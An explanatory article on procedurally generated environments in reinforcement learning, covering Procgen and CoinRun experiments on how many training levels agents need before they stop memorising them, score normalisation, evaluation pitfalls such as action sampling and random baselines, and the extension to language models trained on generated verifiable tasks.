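# Procedurally generated environments and generalisation in reinforcement learning, from Procgen to language models

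## What are procedurally generated environments, and what counts as generalisation?

A procedurally generated environment is a program that builds a new level, puzzle or task from a random number. The technique comes from video games, where it spares designers from drawing every map by hand. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a software agent learns by trial and error, researchers adopted it in the late 2010s because a generator that can produce billions of levels lets them train an agent on some levels and test it on others. Until then, most of them had tested an agent on the same game it had practised. More recently, developers of large language models have begun using generators to supply practice problems whose answers a computer can check. In both fields, generators help researchers find out whether a high score in training reflects a skill that carries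 over to new cases, which they call generalisation.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

At each step, an agent receives an observation, such as the current screen of a game, and chooses an action, such as a button press. The environment then moves to a new state and gives a reward, which is a number, such as ten points for a coin. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point, such as the loss of the last life, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the average return. This set-up is formally called a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward function and a distribution over starting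 states.

Many of the game experiments use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a training method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between collecting experience with the current policy and updating the policy in several passes over that experience. A clipping rule removes the incentive for large changes to the policy.

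### Why Atari scores could not tell skill from memory

The standard test of such agents in the 2010s was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of some 60 Atari 2600 games. Researchers trained an agent on a game and reported its score on that same game. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) pointed out that the original console had no source of randomness, so each game always began in the same state and the same button presses always led to the same outcome. An agent could score well by memorising a good sequence of presses, without reacting to the screen.

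Machado and colleagues tested an algorithm, the Brute, that does more or less this. It stores a tree of all the histories it has been through, repeats the best run found so far, and occasionally tries a random action in search of a better one. After 50 million frames of the game Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, while DQN, a well-known neural-network agent, averaged 3,501. The Brute did not win on every game (in Freeway it scored 1.1 against DQN's 32.2), but a test it can win by repeating past actions is a poor test of skill. The researchers then changed the emulator so that, at every step, it had a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's average on Asterix fell to 308 points, while DQN's fell only to 3,123.

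So DQN was not replaying a fixed script, but repeated actions do not show whether it had learned anything that would carry over to different levels, because the agent still meets nearly the same situations over and over. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) raised this objection in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on Procgen, their suite of 16 games with generated levels. They imitated the Atari arrangement by giving an agent the same levels in the same order in every episode. The agent moved on when it finished a level, and the episode ended when it failed. In most of the games, it became competent on the first several levels. When the researchers drew the levels at random instead, they found that the agent had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Because the agents played Procgen games rather than Atari ones, the experiment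 is stronger evidence against using a fixed sequence of levels than against any particular Atari agent.

### How a seed becomes a level

Procedural generation replaces a fixed game with many variations of it. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) introduces a simple example called CoinRun. A character starts at the far left of a side-scrolling course, and a single coin lies at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The coin gives a fixed reward and is the only source of reward. The episode ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps.

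The generator starts from a seed, a number that fixes all of its random choices. It first draws a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3, with equal probability. The difficulty influences later draws, which set how many sections the course has, how long and high each section is, and how often obstacles appear. Levels can range from short, flat courses with a couple of obstacles to long, crowded ones. The same seed always gives the same level, so a researcher can write down a whole training set as a list of numbers. CoinRun has 2³² seeds, a little over four billion. In one run, Cobbe and colleagues gave an agent a fresh seed for every episode, and it met only about two million different levels.

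A seed is an arbitrary label. The levels generated from seeds 41 and 42 need not resemble each other, and a researcher can't tell from the numbers which level is longer. Different seeds can also produce the same level. The same researchers built a maze game whose mazes vary from 3 to 25 cells across, and a 3-by-3 maze has so few possible layouts that two seeds can easily produce the same one.

### Contexts, training sets and the generalisation gap

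Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe these environments with a contextual Markov decision process, which is an ordinary Markov decision process with an added context *c*. The environment draws *c* from a distribution *p(c)* at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. The context may affect where the agent starts, what it observes, what its actions do and what earns a reward, but the set of available actions is the same for every context. In CoinRun the context is the seed, so each context gives one level, and the game is the collection of all levels. The definition doesn't specify whether the agent can see the context. A CoinRun agent sees the screen but not the seed.

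Training and testing then use two sets of contexts, C_train and C_test. In one common Procgen protocol, C_train is a fixed list of 200 seeds and C_test is every seed the generator accepts. C_test therefore includes the 200 training seeds, but they are far too few to matter. The test is zero-shot, meaning the agent gets no further training on the test levels. It may use its memory to adapt within an episode, but it cannot carry anything over to the next.

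Write R(π, C) for the average return of a policy π over levels drawn from the set C. The generalisation gap is

GenGap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test).

Suppose a coin is worth 10 and two agents train on the same 200 levels. Agent A collects the coin on 190 of them, so its average training return is 190 × 10 / 200 = 9.5. On 1,000 new levels it collects 900 coins, an average of 9.0. Agent B also averages 9.5 in training, but it collects only 650 coins on the new levels, an average of 6.5. The gap between training and test averages is 0.5 for A and 3.0 for B, though the two agents look equally good on the training levels. Real networks can show a similar pattern. Cobbe and colleagues trained two architectures on 500 CoinRun levels and got training scores of about 98 and 99, but test scores of about 71 and 80.

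The gap is misleading on its own. An agent that presses buttons at random might average 0.5 on both sets of levels, giving it a gap of zero. A half-trained agent that scores 6.0 in training and 5.9 on new levels has a smaller gap than A but plays much worse. The test levels may also happen to be easier or harder than the training levels, which changes the gap for reasons unrelated to learning. Kirk and colleagues recommend comparing agents by test score first, and using the gap only to break ties or when users care more about an agent performing as it did in training than about the highest expected score.

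### Three tests of increasing difficulty

The formula works for any two sets of contexts, so a small gap means little unless we know how the test set differs from the training set.

The easiest test of generalisation uses new levels from the same generator with the same settings. This matches the usual practice in supervised learning, where training and test examples come from the same distribution. An agent that has only memorised its training levels will fail, so an agent that passes has learned something that holds across the levels this generator tends to produce, though their range may be narrow.

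A harder test shifts the distribution, usually towards larger or more difficult levels. An agent might train on mazes up to 15 cells across and then face mazes of 25. In their survey, Kirk and colleagues distinguish interpolation, where the test values lie within the range seen in training, from extrapolation, where they lie outside it. Their example is a simulated world with adjustable friction and gravity. In training, friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies over the same range while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in a new way. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 is outside the training range, and they see no reason to expect a standard agent to cope with it without some prior knowledge. Such tests require direct control over these quantities, and Kirk and colleagues criticise seed-based benchmarks partly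 because a seed alone does not provide it.

The most demanding test moves the agent to a different environment, such as from CoinRun to a maze game. The rules, the goal and the look of the screen may all change. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) define this test for language-model agents in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* by requiring that no environment be used in both training and testing. They also observe that much of the published evidence that reinforcement learning generalises comes from unseen tasks in a familiar kind of environment, so the term "generalisation" can overstate what an experiment showed.

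This ordering is a rule of thumb. A shift towards smaller mazes could well be easier than no shift at all, and the boundary between environments is partly a matter of judgement. Still, the difference can be large. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the easier tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and its score on the harder WebShop tasks rose by 60 points. Training on all of WebShop raised the model's score in four other environments by less than 5 points on average.

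### Language models in the same frame

A language model fits this frame with little adjustment. The prompt is the starting state, the text that the model generates is the action, and a program called a verifier checks the answer and returns the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A verifiably correct answer earns a fixed reward, and any other answer earns zero. Earlier practice used a second model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, to score answers. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole response as one action in a one-step episode. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) instead treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, with the prompt plus the text so far as the state and the reward arriving at the end. The total reward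 is the same under both descriptions. If a correct answer is worth 1, the expected return is the probability of a correct answer, as *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, so for these models a generalisation gap is a difference between two accuracies.

Models that browse websites or edit code act over many steps, and what they observe depends on their earlier actions. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes such an agent using a space of contexts, from which a task prompt comes at the start of each episode. This is almost the survey's definition of a contextual Markov decision process, with the task prompt in place of the seed.

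In procedural generation for language models, a task generator and its verifier together correspond to a game, and each generated problem corresponds to a level. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifiable environment as a prompt template, a program that generates problems, and a verifier. Its sorting environment draws a list of numbers, puts it into a prompt that asks for ascending order, and compares the model's answer with the output of a sorting program. A higher difficulty setting makes the list longer. In the Sudoku environment, the verifier only checks that the answer obeys the rules, since a puzzle may have several solutions.

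| | CoinRun | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | the game | the task generator and its verifier |
| Level | one obstacle course | one list to sort |
| What fixes the level | a seed | the length and contents of the list |
| Difficulty | 1, 2 or 3 | a whole number from 0 upwards |
| Reward | for reaching the coin | for a correctly sorted list |
| Held-out level | a course from a new seed | a new list |
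| Held-out environment | another game | a generator absent from training, such as Sudoku |

The same scheme also works for much larger tasks. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator of research problems, such as devising a loss function for image classifiers, in which a short configuration file serves as the seed.

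A CoinRun agent usually starts from random weights and learns only from its training levels, whereas a language model has been trained on an enormous amount of text before reinforcement learning begins. This difference affects every test of generalisation. Goldie and colleagues worry that a model's training text may include published solutions to fixed collections of tasks. A generator removes part of this worry, because a new list of forty random numbers is almost certainly not in that text. The text does cover sorting itself, so for a language model, a held-out environment is one that was not used in the reinforcement-learning stage, even though the earlier training may have included a good deal of text about the task.

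## How many levels does an agent need before it stops memorising them?

Between 2018 and 2020, several research groups trained game-playing agents on different numbers of levels and tested them on new ones. In a very simple game, about a thousand training levels were enough for an agent to do as well on new levels as on the ones it had trained on. CoinRun required several thousand, and one maze game required more than 60,000. These figures depend on the network and the amount of training. They also don't show when extra levels stop being useful, because an agent can keep improving after it scores equally well on training levels and new ones.

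### Agents that memorise mazes

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) uses a small maze game to measure memorisation. Each maze contains two objects that add a point each, two that subtract a point each, and a key that adds 0.1 and ends the episode. An agent that hasn't picked up the key after 200 steps loses a point. The best possible score is 2.1, and an agent that moves at random scores below zero on average. The easiest version is an empty 9-by-9 room, and the hardest is a 13-by-13 grid whose walls form tunnels.

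The researchers trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and tested them on separate seeds. For each condition they ran 20 training jobs and kept those with the best training scores. The best agents reached the maximum score on their training levels in every condition, but their scores on new levels varied widely. In the empty room, agents with the standard image-processing network averaged −0.1 on new levels after training on 10 levels, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000. In the tunnels, agents scored nearly as well on new levels as on old ones only when they had trained on more than 1,000 levels.

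One agent that had trained on ten tunnel mazes collected everything efficiently on a training maze. On a new maze, it took the nearest object and then stayed in the same corner until time ran out, losing points by walking into walls.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much a network could memorise when there was nothing else to learn. They used each level's seed to decide whether to flip the sign of each object's reward, with probability one half, so a bomb might be good in one level and bad in the next. An agent could then score well only by remembering individual levels. Agents still averaged 2.1 on 100 of these levels, 2.0 on 1,000 and 1.2 on 10,000, while their scores on normal new levels were below zero. The network evidently began to run out of capacity somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 levels. Yet with consistent rewards, the same kind of network trained on 1,000 levels did almost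 perfectly on new ones, so it learned the general rule even though it had room to memorise every level.

The standard precautions against memorising did little. Zhang and colleagues trained agents with sticky actions, the random repeats that had exposed the Brute on Atari, and with random starting positions. These agents did somewhat better on new levels, but in the empty room they could still learn the levels with random rewards almost perfectly.

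The same techniques were poor at detecting agents that had memorised their levels. With sticky actions, agents trained on 10 levels and on 10,000 got similar scores on their own training levels, even though their scores on new levels differed hugely. A repeated action usually leaves the agent only a cell or so off its usual route, and a neural network responds to nearly identical pictures in nearly the same way. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a "soft" lookup table. Starting an agent far from its usual position could reveal that it had memorised ten mazes, but this didn't work for an agent trained on many mazes with random rewards, because that agent had learned to find its way around and had memorised only which objects to collect. Researchers therefore need separate test levels even in a game with plenty of randomness.

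### Why memorising pays

*Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) showed mathematically that an agent with few training levels has a good reason to memorise them. In a game like CoinRun, an agent normally can't know what lies beyond the edge of the screen. With only 100 training levels, though, it may be able to identify the level from the background or an unusual feature. If only one level has two enemies before the first platform, for example, an agent that recognises that level can also know what comes next.

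Bertran and colleagues compare the result to speed-running, in which a human player who knows a level by heart races through it. A player new to the level has to slow down where there might be a hazard. Training usually discounts later rewards, so a coin is worth slightly more the sooner the agent gets it, and an agent that plays like a speed-runner earns more reward.

Let *V_I(π)* be the average discounted return of a policy π on a finite set *I* of training levels, and let *V(π)* be its average over all the levels the game can produce. Let π_I be the best policy for the training set, which may use clues about which level it is in. Let π_G be the best policy for the game as a whole, which uses the past only to work out the current state of play. Then

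V_I(π_I) ≥ V_I(π_G), but V(π_G) ≥ V(π_I).

Training maximises the return on *I*, so it pushes the agent towards π_I even where π_G would do better on new levels. Adding levels weakens this push, because any given clue then fits several levels with different continuations, and the average over the training set approaches the average over the game. The inequalities hold for a training set of any size, so the number of levels a particular game requires has to be found by experiment.

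### Hand-made levels and generated ones

Ordinary video games often have a few dozen levels at most. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) wrote level generators for four simple games that each came with five hand-made levels. In one of these games, a version of Zelda, the player must find a key and leave through a door without being killed by enemies.

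After 60 million steps of training on a single hand-made Zelda level, an agent scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level. On hard generated levels, where the maximum was 6.87, it scored 0.51, against 0.22 for random actions. It did worse than random actions on three of the four other hand-made levels. An agent trained on four hand-made levels scored high on all four, but only 2.37 on hard generated levels. An agent trained on a newly generated hard level in every episode scored 3.56 on hard generated levels.

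So training on generated levels helped agents play other generated levels. But on the fifth hand-made level, which neither agent had seen, the agent trained on four hand-made levels scored 1.91 and the one trained on generated levels scored −0.62. A single test level and four training runs per method are thin evidence, but the other games also show that the generator matters. In Solarfox, an agent trained on generated levels did about as well on hand-made ones. In Frogs, the best agent won 57% of hard generated levels and none of the five hand-made ones. One of those five starts the player beside a river, which the generator never does, but Justesen and colleagues couldn't fully explain the failures on the other four. An unlimited supply of levels stops an agent from memorising particular ones, but the agent can still become too specialised in the kind of level the generator makes.

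*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) introduced an OpenAI benchmark with a larger collection of hand-made levels. It used 58 levels from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games and held out 11 for testing. An agent could train on the other 47 for any length of time, then practise for a million steps on each test level, so the test was not zero-shot. Its score on each test level was averaged over all of that practice. Reaching the end of a level was worth 9,000 points, plus up to 1,000 for speed.

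PPO scored 1,489 when it started each test level from scratch and 3,128 when it had first trained on the 47 training levels. The earlier training helped, but a different algorithm, Rainbow, scored 2,749 without any. Four people who had practised on the training levels for two hours averaged 7,438.

Nichol and colleagues also tested the PPO agent at intervals during its training on the 47 levels. Without practice on the test levels, its score on them hardly rose after the first few million training steps. Even with the million steps of practice, its test score stopped improving after about 50 million training steps, while its score on the training levels kept rising. There were few other levels to add to the training set.

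### Counting levels in CoinRun and RandomMazes

A generator removes that limit. Cobbe and colleagues used CoinRun to vary the number of training levels. They trained eight agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, drawing a level at random from the set for each episode, and a ninth on a new random level in every episode. They trained each agent with PPO for 256 million steps, then tested it on new levels with no further learning, averaging results over 10,000 episodes. They repeated the experiment five times with fresh training sets.

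The table gives results for the larger of the paper's two main networks, which comes from an earlier system called IMPALA. Scores are the percentage of levels on which the agent reached the coin.

| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
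| 8,000 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

As the number of CoinRun training levels grows, the training score barely changes, while the score on new levels rises by more than 30 points. Most of that gain comes by 4,000 levels. The choice of network can change the number of levels needed several times over. An agent with a smaller network, trained on 4,000 levels, scored 90.2 on those levels and 78.4 on new ones, and a gap of almost two points remained at 16,000 levels.

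Every agent trained for the same number of steps, so agents with fewer levels also practised each one more. The agent with unlimited levels played about two million episodes. If the others played a similar number, each level came up about 20,000 times in the set of 100 and about 125 times in the set of 16,000. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of variety from the harm of repetition. The Sonic results suggest that repetition adds little once an agent knows its levels. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) reports a similar result for Heist, a Procgen game of locks and keys, where a longer run with more parallel copies of the game raised the score on training levels with no measurable gain on new ones.

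Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment with RandomMazes, the maze game mentioned earlier. The agent sees only the 9-by-9 patch of cells around it, so they added a memory component to the larger network to help it remember where it has been. With 1,000 training levels, the agent solved 92.1% of the training mazes and 68.1% of new ones. With 16,000 levels the scores were 99.2% and 87.5%, and with 64,000 they were 98.6% and 97.7%. The gap disappeared at 128,000 levels, where the agent solved 99.1% of both.

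At 4,000 levels, the generalisation gap was about 15 points in RandomMazes and less than 2 in CoinRun, even though a person would probably find RandomMazes simpler because only the player moves. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the need for memory makes generalisation harder, and they question whether their memory component suited the task. They changed both the game and the network, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

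### The count across sixteen games

Cobbe and colleagues ran a broader test on the 16 games of the Procgen suite. They trained PPO agents on each game for 200 million steps, using training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and four runs per condition. In almost every game, the agents overfitted strongly to small training sets. They needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

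That upper figure is well below the number RandomMazes needed, even though one of the 16 games, Maze, builds its mazes with the same algorithm and in the same range of sizes. Maze shows the agent the whole maze by default, while RandomMazes hides most of it. If the 10,000 figure applies to Maze, this probably explains part of the difference, though the two experiments also used different networks and amounts of training.

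Training agents on every size of level set takes too much compute for everyday research, so Cobbe and colleagues recommend a standard set of 500 levels per game at the harder of Procgen's two settings. They chose 500 because it is near the point where scores on new levels begin to improve. The usual Procgen test therefore uses a training set small enough that many agents still overfit heavily, which makes it easier to see whether a new method helps. It doesn't show how well the method would do with plenty of levels.

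Their experiment with a fixed sequence of levels, described in the previous section, shows what happens when an agent trains on very few levels. The sequence had no upper limit, but the agent rarely got past the twentieth level in any game, so it effectively trained on about 20. The levels always came in the same order, and every failure sent the agent back to the start, so it practised the first few far more than the rest. This explains why its training scores were so misleading. Twenty levels is far fewer than even the 100 that produced strong overfitting elsewhere, and the researchers ran this experiment at the easier setting.

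Training on more levels also helps algorithms other than PPO. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) trained MuZero, an agent that learns a model of the game and uses it to plan ahead, on 10, 100, 500 or unlimited levels of each Procgen game. Training on more levels again improved scores on new ones. Giving MuZero an additional training task, such as predicting what it would see next, barely helped with 10 levels but made a large difference with 100 or more. A method that seems useless on a few levels may therefore be a good one, and researchers who test only on fixed games could miss it.

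### Why training scores can rise as levels are added

In many Procgen games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels raised the agent's training score. In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, the training score usually falls as the training set grows, because there is more to learn in the same time. Cobbe and colleagues had already seen the score rise in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder relative of CoinRun with larger levels, coins scattered over many platforms, and monsters moving among them. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting all of them earns another 9. The agents trained for two billion steps, about eight times as long as in CoinRun.

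| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

The training score falls as the number of training levels grows to 1,600, as expected if the agent is memorising levels and has more of them to memorise. At that point it does nearly as well on new levels as on the ones it trained on, so most of what it has learned must be general skill. Beyond 1,600, both scores rise together. The gap between them has closed by 25,600 levels, but an agent trained on unlimited levels still scores almost 4 points more on new ones, so a researcher who looked only at the gap would have stopped adding levels much too early.

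Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise in training score to an implicit curriculum. Some generated levels are much easier than others, and an agent can earn its first rewards on the easy ones. What it learns there helps it with harder levels, although nobody has put the levels in order. They argue that a larger training set makes the agent more likely to learn skills that carry over between training levels, which raises its training score too.

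Neither the CoinRun paper nor the Procgen paper, which reports the same pattern, tests this explanation. A test would compare training sets of equal size with different mixes of easy and hard levels. The mix can hardly explain the rise between 1,600 and 100,000 levels, because random samples of those sizes should contain easy and hard levels in about the same proportions. The other part of the explanation seems more promising: once there are too many levels to memorise, general skills become the best way to score well even on the training set.

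The agents had not finished learning CoinRun-Platforms after two billion steps, so the table shows only how much they had learned by that point. With unlimited levels, an agent needed about six billion steps to stop improving, at a score of around 20. Extra levels may therefore have made the agents learn faster without changing their final scores.

Other experiments support the idea that easy levels help with hard ones. In each of eight Procgen games, Cobbe and colleagues picked one level so hard that random actions almost never earn a reward. PPO agents trained only on that level still scored zero after 200 million steps. In Frogs, Justesen and colleagues varied the difficulty. An agent trained only on the hardest generated levels never won one in testing. Another started on the easiest levels, with the difficulty rising slightly after each win and falling after each loss, and reached the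 57% win rate mentioned above. The same scheme did worse than training only on hard levels in Solarfox and Boulderdash, where the agent never progressed to the hard levels.

*Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) introduced a method that trains an agent more often on the levels from which it seems likely to learn most. In games with rare rewards, the selection shifted from easier levels to harder ones. On one set of maze tasks in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), an agent trained with this method on 6,000 levels outscored one trained on levels drawn evenly from about four billion. The choice of levels can therefore matter more than their number. These results support the implicit curriculum only indirectly, though, because the CoinRun and Procgen agents trained on levels drawn at random.

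## How is Procgen built, and what do its scores measure?

Procgen became a popular test of whether a new training method helps agents on levels they have not seen. Researchers usually summarise its results in one or two numbers, such as the average score on new levels and the generalisation gap. The meaning of these numbers depends on how Cobbe and colleagues built the games and rescaled the scores, and on testing details that researchers often inherit from existing code.

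### Sixteen games and two protocols

In all 16 games, the agent sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels at each step and picks one of the same 15 actions, so a researcher can run the same network and code on every game. Many of the games borrow from arcade classics. In Miner, a robot digs through dirt to collect diamonds and dies if a boulder or a diamond falls on it. In StarPilot, the player flies a ship through enemy fire, and in BigFish, a fish eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. A level's seed determines its layout, its artwork, and where and when objects appear. Nothing else is random, so the same actions on the same level always lead to the same result.

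Cobbe and colleagues designed the games mainly to test vision and quick reactions, and by default the games require little memory. The researchers believe that more than 99% of the levels are solvable, though the generators don't guarantee it. CoinRun is much harder in Procgen than it was before, because the earlier version showed the character's speed on the screen and the Procgen version doesn't. CoinRun scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

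Every game has an easy and a hard setting. The setting changes the range of levels that the generator draws from, but individual levels still vary widely. Tan, Wang and Wang (2023), in *C-Procgen*, show that some levels in easy mode are harder than some in hard mode. Each setting has its own recommended test of generalisation:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels per game | 200 | 500 |
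| Training steps per game | 25 million | 200 million |
| Computing time per run | about 3 GPU-hours | about 24 GPU-hours |
| Test levels | the generator's full range | the generator's full range |

A single run on all 16 games takes about 48 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) at the easy setting and 384 at the hard one, so running a hard-mode experiment ten times takes about 3,840 GPU-hours.

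Cobbe and colleagues also use the suite to measure how quickly agents learn, training and testing them on the full range of levels. A published Procgen score can come from either kind of experiment, but only experiments with a limited training set show how well an agent does after seeing few levels.

### Putting the games on one scale

A raw score of 10 is perfect in CoinRun and poor in StarPilot. To average across games, Cobbe and colleagues convert each score to a normalised return:

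R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

Here R is the agent's average return in a game, and R_min and R_max are fixed constants for that game and difficulty setting. For Miner at the easy setting, the constants are 1.5 and 13, so an agent that averages 5.93 gets (5.93 − 1.5) / (13 − 1.5) = 4.43 / 11.5, or about 0.39. At the hard setting R_max is 20, so the same raw score would give about 0.24.

The researchers found R_min by training an agent that couldn't see the screen. In CoinRun this agent averages 5 out of 10, which means it reaches the coin on half the levels. An agent with a normalised return of zero can therefore still succeed on many levels.

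The upper constant has a different meaning in different games. In 11 of them, including CoinRun and Miner, it is the best possible score, which was easy to work out. In three others, the researchers generated many levels and averaged the highest achievable score. For StarPilot and FruitBot, they used the score that PPO reached after 8 billion steps, 40 times the usual hard-mode run, and judged those agents to be very close to optimal. A score of 1 therefore means perfect play in CoinRun, but in StarPilot it means only that an agent matched one very long training run.

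Procgen's main score is the mean of the normalised returns from its 16 games. An agent that scores 0.5 in every game gets the same mean as one that scores 1 in eight games and 0 in the other eight.

### What a gap can hide

A bad agent can have a small gap, and Cobbe and colleagues warn that this explains some of the small gaps they measured. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, the independent researcher Abhisek Keshari suggests comparing trained agents with an agent that acts at random, whose score is the random floor.

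Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 easy levels in each of eight games. The main experiment lasted 8 million steps and used two image-processing networks, with three runs of each per game. Keshari then tested the agents on their training levels and on 100 held-out levels, and ran the random agent on the same levels with the same code.

In CoinRun, agents trained on only 200 levels averaged 5.74 on those levels and 5.72 on held-out ones. The random agent scored 3.28 on the held-out levels, and the blind agent used to set R_min scored 5, so the trained agents had learned very little. Their scores therefore had little room to fall on new levels, which makes the gap of 0.02 weak evidence of generalisation.

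An agent can beat the random floor and still do worse than one that can't see the game. In Dodgeball, the trained agents scored 1.09 on held-out levels, clearly above the floor of 0.47 but below the blind agent's 1.5.

The floor also helps in interpreting large gaps. In the longer Heist runs, which lasted 25 million steps, the agents averaged 6.94 on training levels and 3.00 on held-out ones, while the random agent scored 3.54 and 3.15. One of the two networks had a gap 1.06 points smaller than the other's, a statistically clear difference. But both networks scored close to chance on held-out levels, and over a third of the difference came from the first network's lower training score, so the smaller gap is weak evidence that it generalised better.

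### One network, two scores

A trained PPO policy gives each of the 15 actions a probability. To test it, a researcher has to decide how to turn those probabilities into moves. One way is to sample, so that an action with a probability of 30% comes up 30% of the time. Another is always to take the most probable action. Keshari tested the same networks both ways on the same held-out levels. These are the average returns after 8 million training steps in five of the eight games:

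| Game | Random floor | Sampled action | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, the same network scores five times the random floor when it samples its actions, but below the floor in all six runs when it takes the most probable action. In FruitBot, taking the most probable action scores higher than sampling in all six runs, so no fixed correction converts one kind of score into the other.

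A level of Heist gives a reward of either 0 or 10, so these scores convert directly to success rates. The trained policy finished about 29% of held-out levels when its actions were sampled and about 5% when it always took the most probable action. Random play finished about 32%. The difference between 29% and 32% is within the noise, so sampling did no better than chance, and taking the most probable action did much worse. Without the random-play score, a reader might think that sampling had inflated the result.

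Keshari first suggests that an agent's preferred action can be worse than a random one because an undecided agent can get stuck. If it slightly prefers to walk left and there is a wall on its left, it may keep walking into the wall, whereas random moves would eventually free it.

The other suggestion involves duplicate actions. In Miner, three of the 15 actions move the robot left. Suppose a policy gives each of them a probability of 15% and gives "up" 20%. The total probability of moving left is 45%, but the single most probable action is up. Keshari tested this explanation by adding the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. The change didn't significantly raise the score in any of the eight games, and Miner's fell from 0.60 to 0.47. This suggests that agents are getting stuck, though the experiment didn't test that directly.

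Keshari also checked the published code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven of them test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of agents trained with PPO or similar methods. In nine, sampling isn't set explicitly in the test code but is inherited from elsewhere. Six of the eleven also report a running average of test scores collected during training, which mixes several versions of the network. The projects treat training and test levels the same way, so the two scores behind each gap are comparable, and Keshari doesn't claim that any published number is wrong. The risk is in comparing a score from sampled actions with one from code that takes the most probable action.

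The agents in this study were weak. Most trained for 8 million steps instead of the standard 25 million, without the usual rescaling of rewards, and their mean normalised return on held-out levels was only 0.19. A better-trained agent is often more decisive, and then the two action rules nearly coincide, as they do in StarPilot. With six runs per game, the results for BigFish and BossFight were inconclusive. The study also covers only half the suite and one training algorithm. The Heist result seems more reliable, because it persisted at 25 million steps and Cobbe and colleagues' easy-mode agents ended with a score of about 2 on new Heist levels. In any case, the advice to state the action rule and report the random floor is easy to follow, since measuring the floor takes minutes.

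### How many runs does a ranking need?

Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights can end with quite different scores. The choice of test levels adds more noise. When Keshari compared the two networks' held-out scores in Heist on three draws of levels, the p-value ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the draw.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined how much such noise affects published comparisons. Researchers typically report 3 to 10 runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on a set of 26 Atari games and looked at what smaller samples would have shown. A reliable median took closer to 50 or 100 runs, rather than the 20 or 30 that many researchers thought were enough. Few projects have the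 compute for that many runs.

They therefore recommend methods that extract more information from existing runs, such as the interquartile mean. With 16 games and 10 runs each, there are 160 normalised scores. The researcher discards the lowest 40 and the highest 40 and averages the other 80. A few extreme scores have little effect on the result, and it varies less from one set of runs to another than a median does.

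The margin of error comes from a stratified bootstrap. This method randomly draws ten runs from each game's ten, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. The method works well with ten runs per game, but with three the intervals are too narrow.

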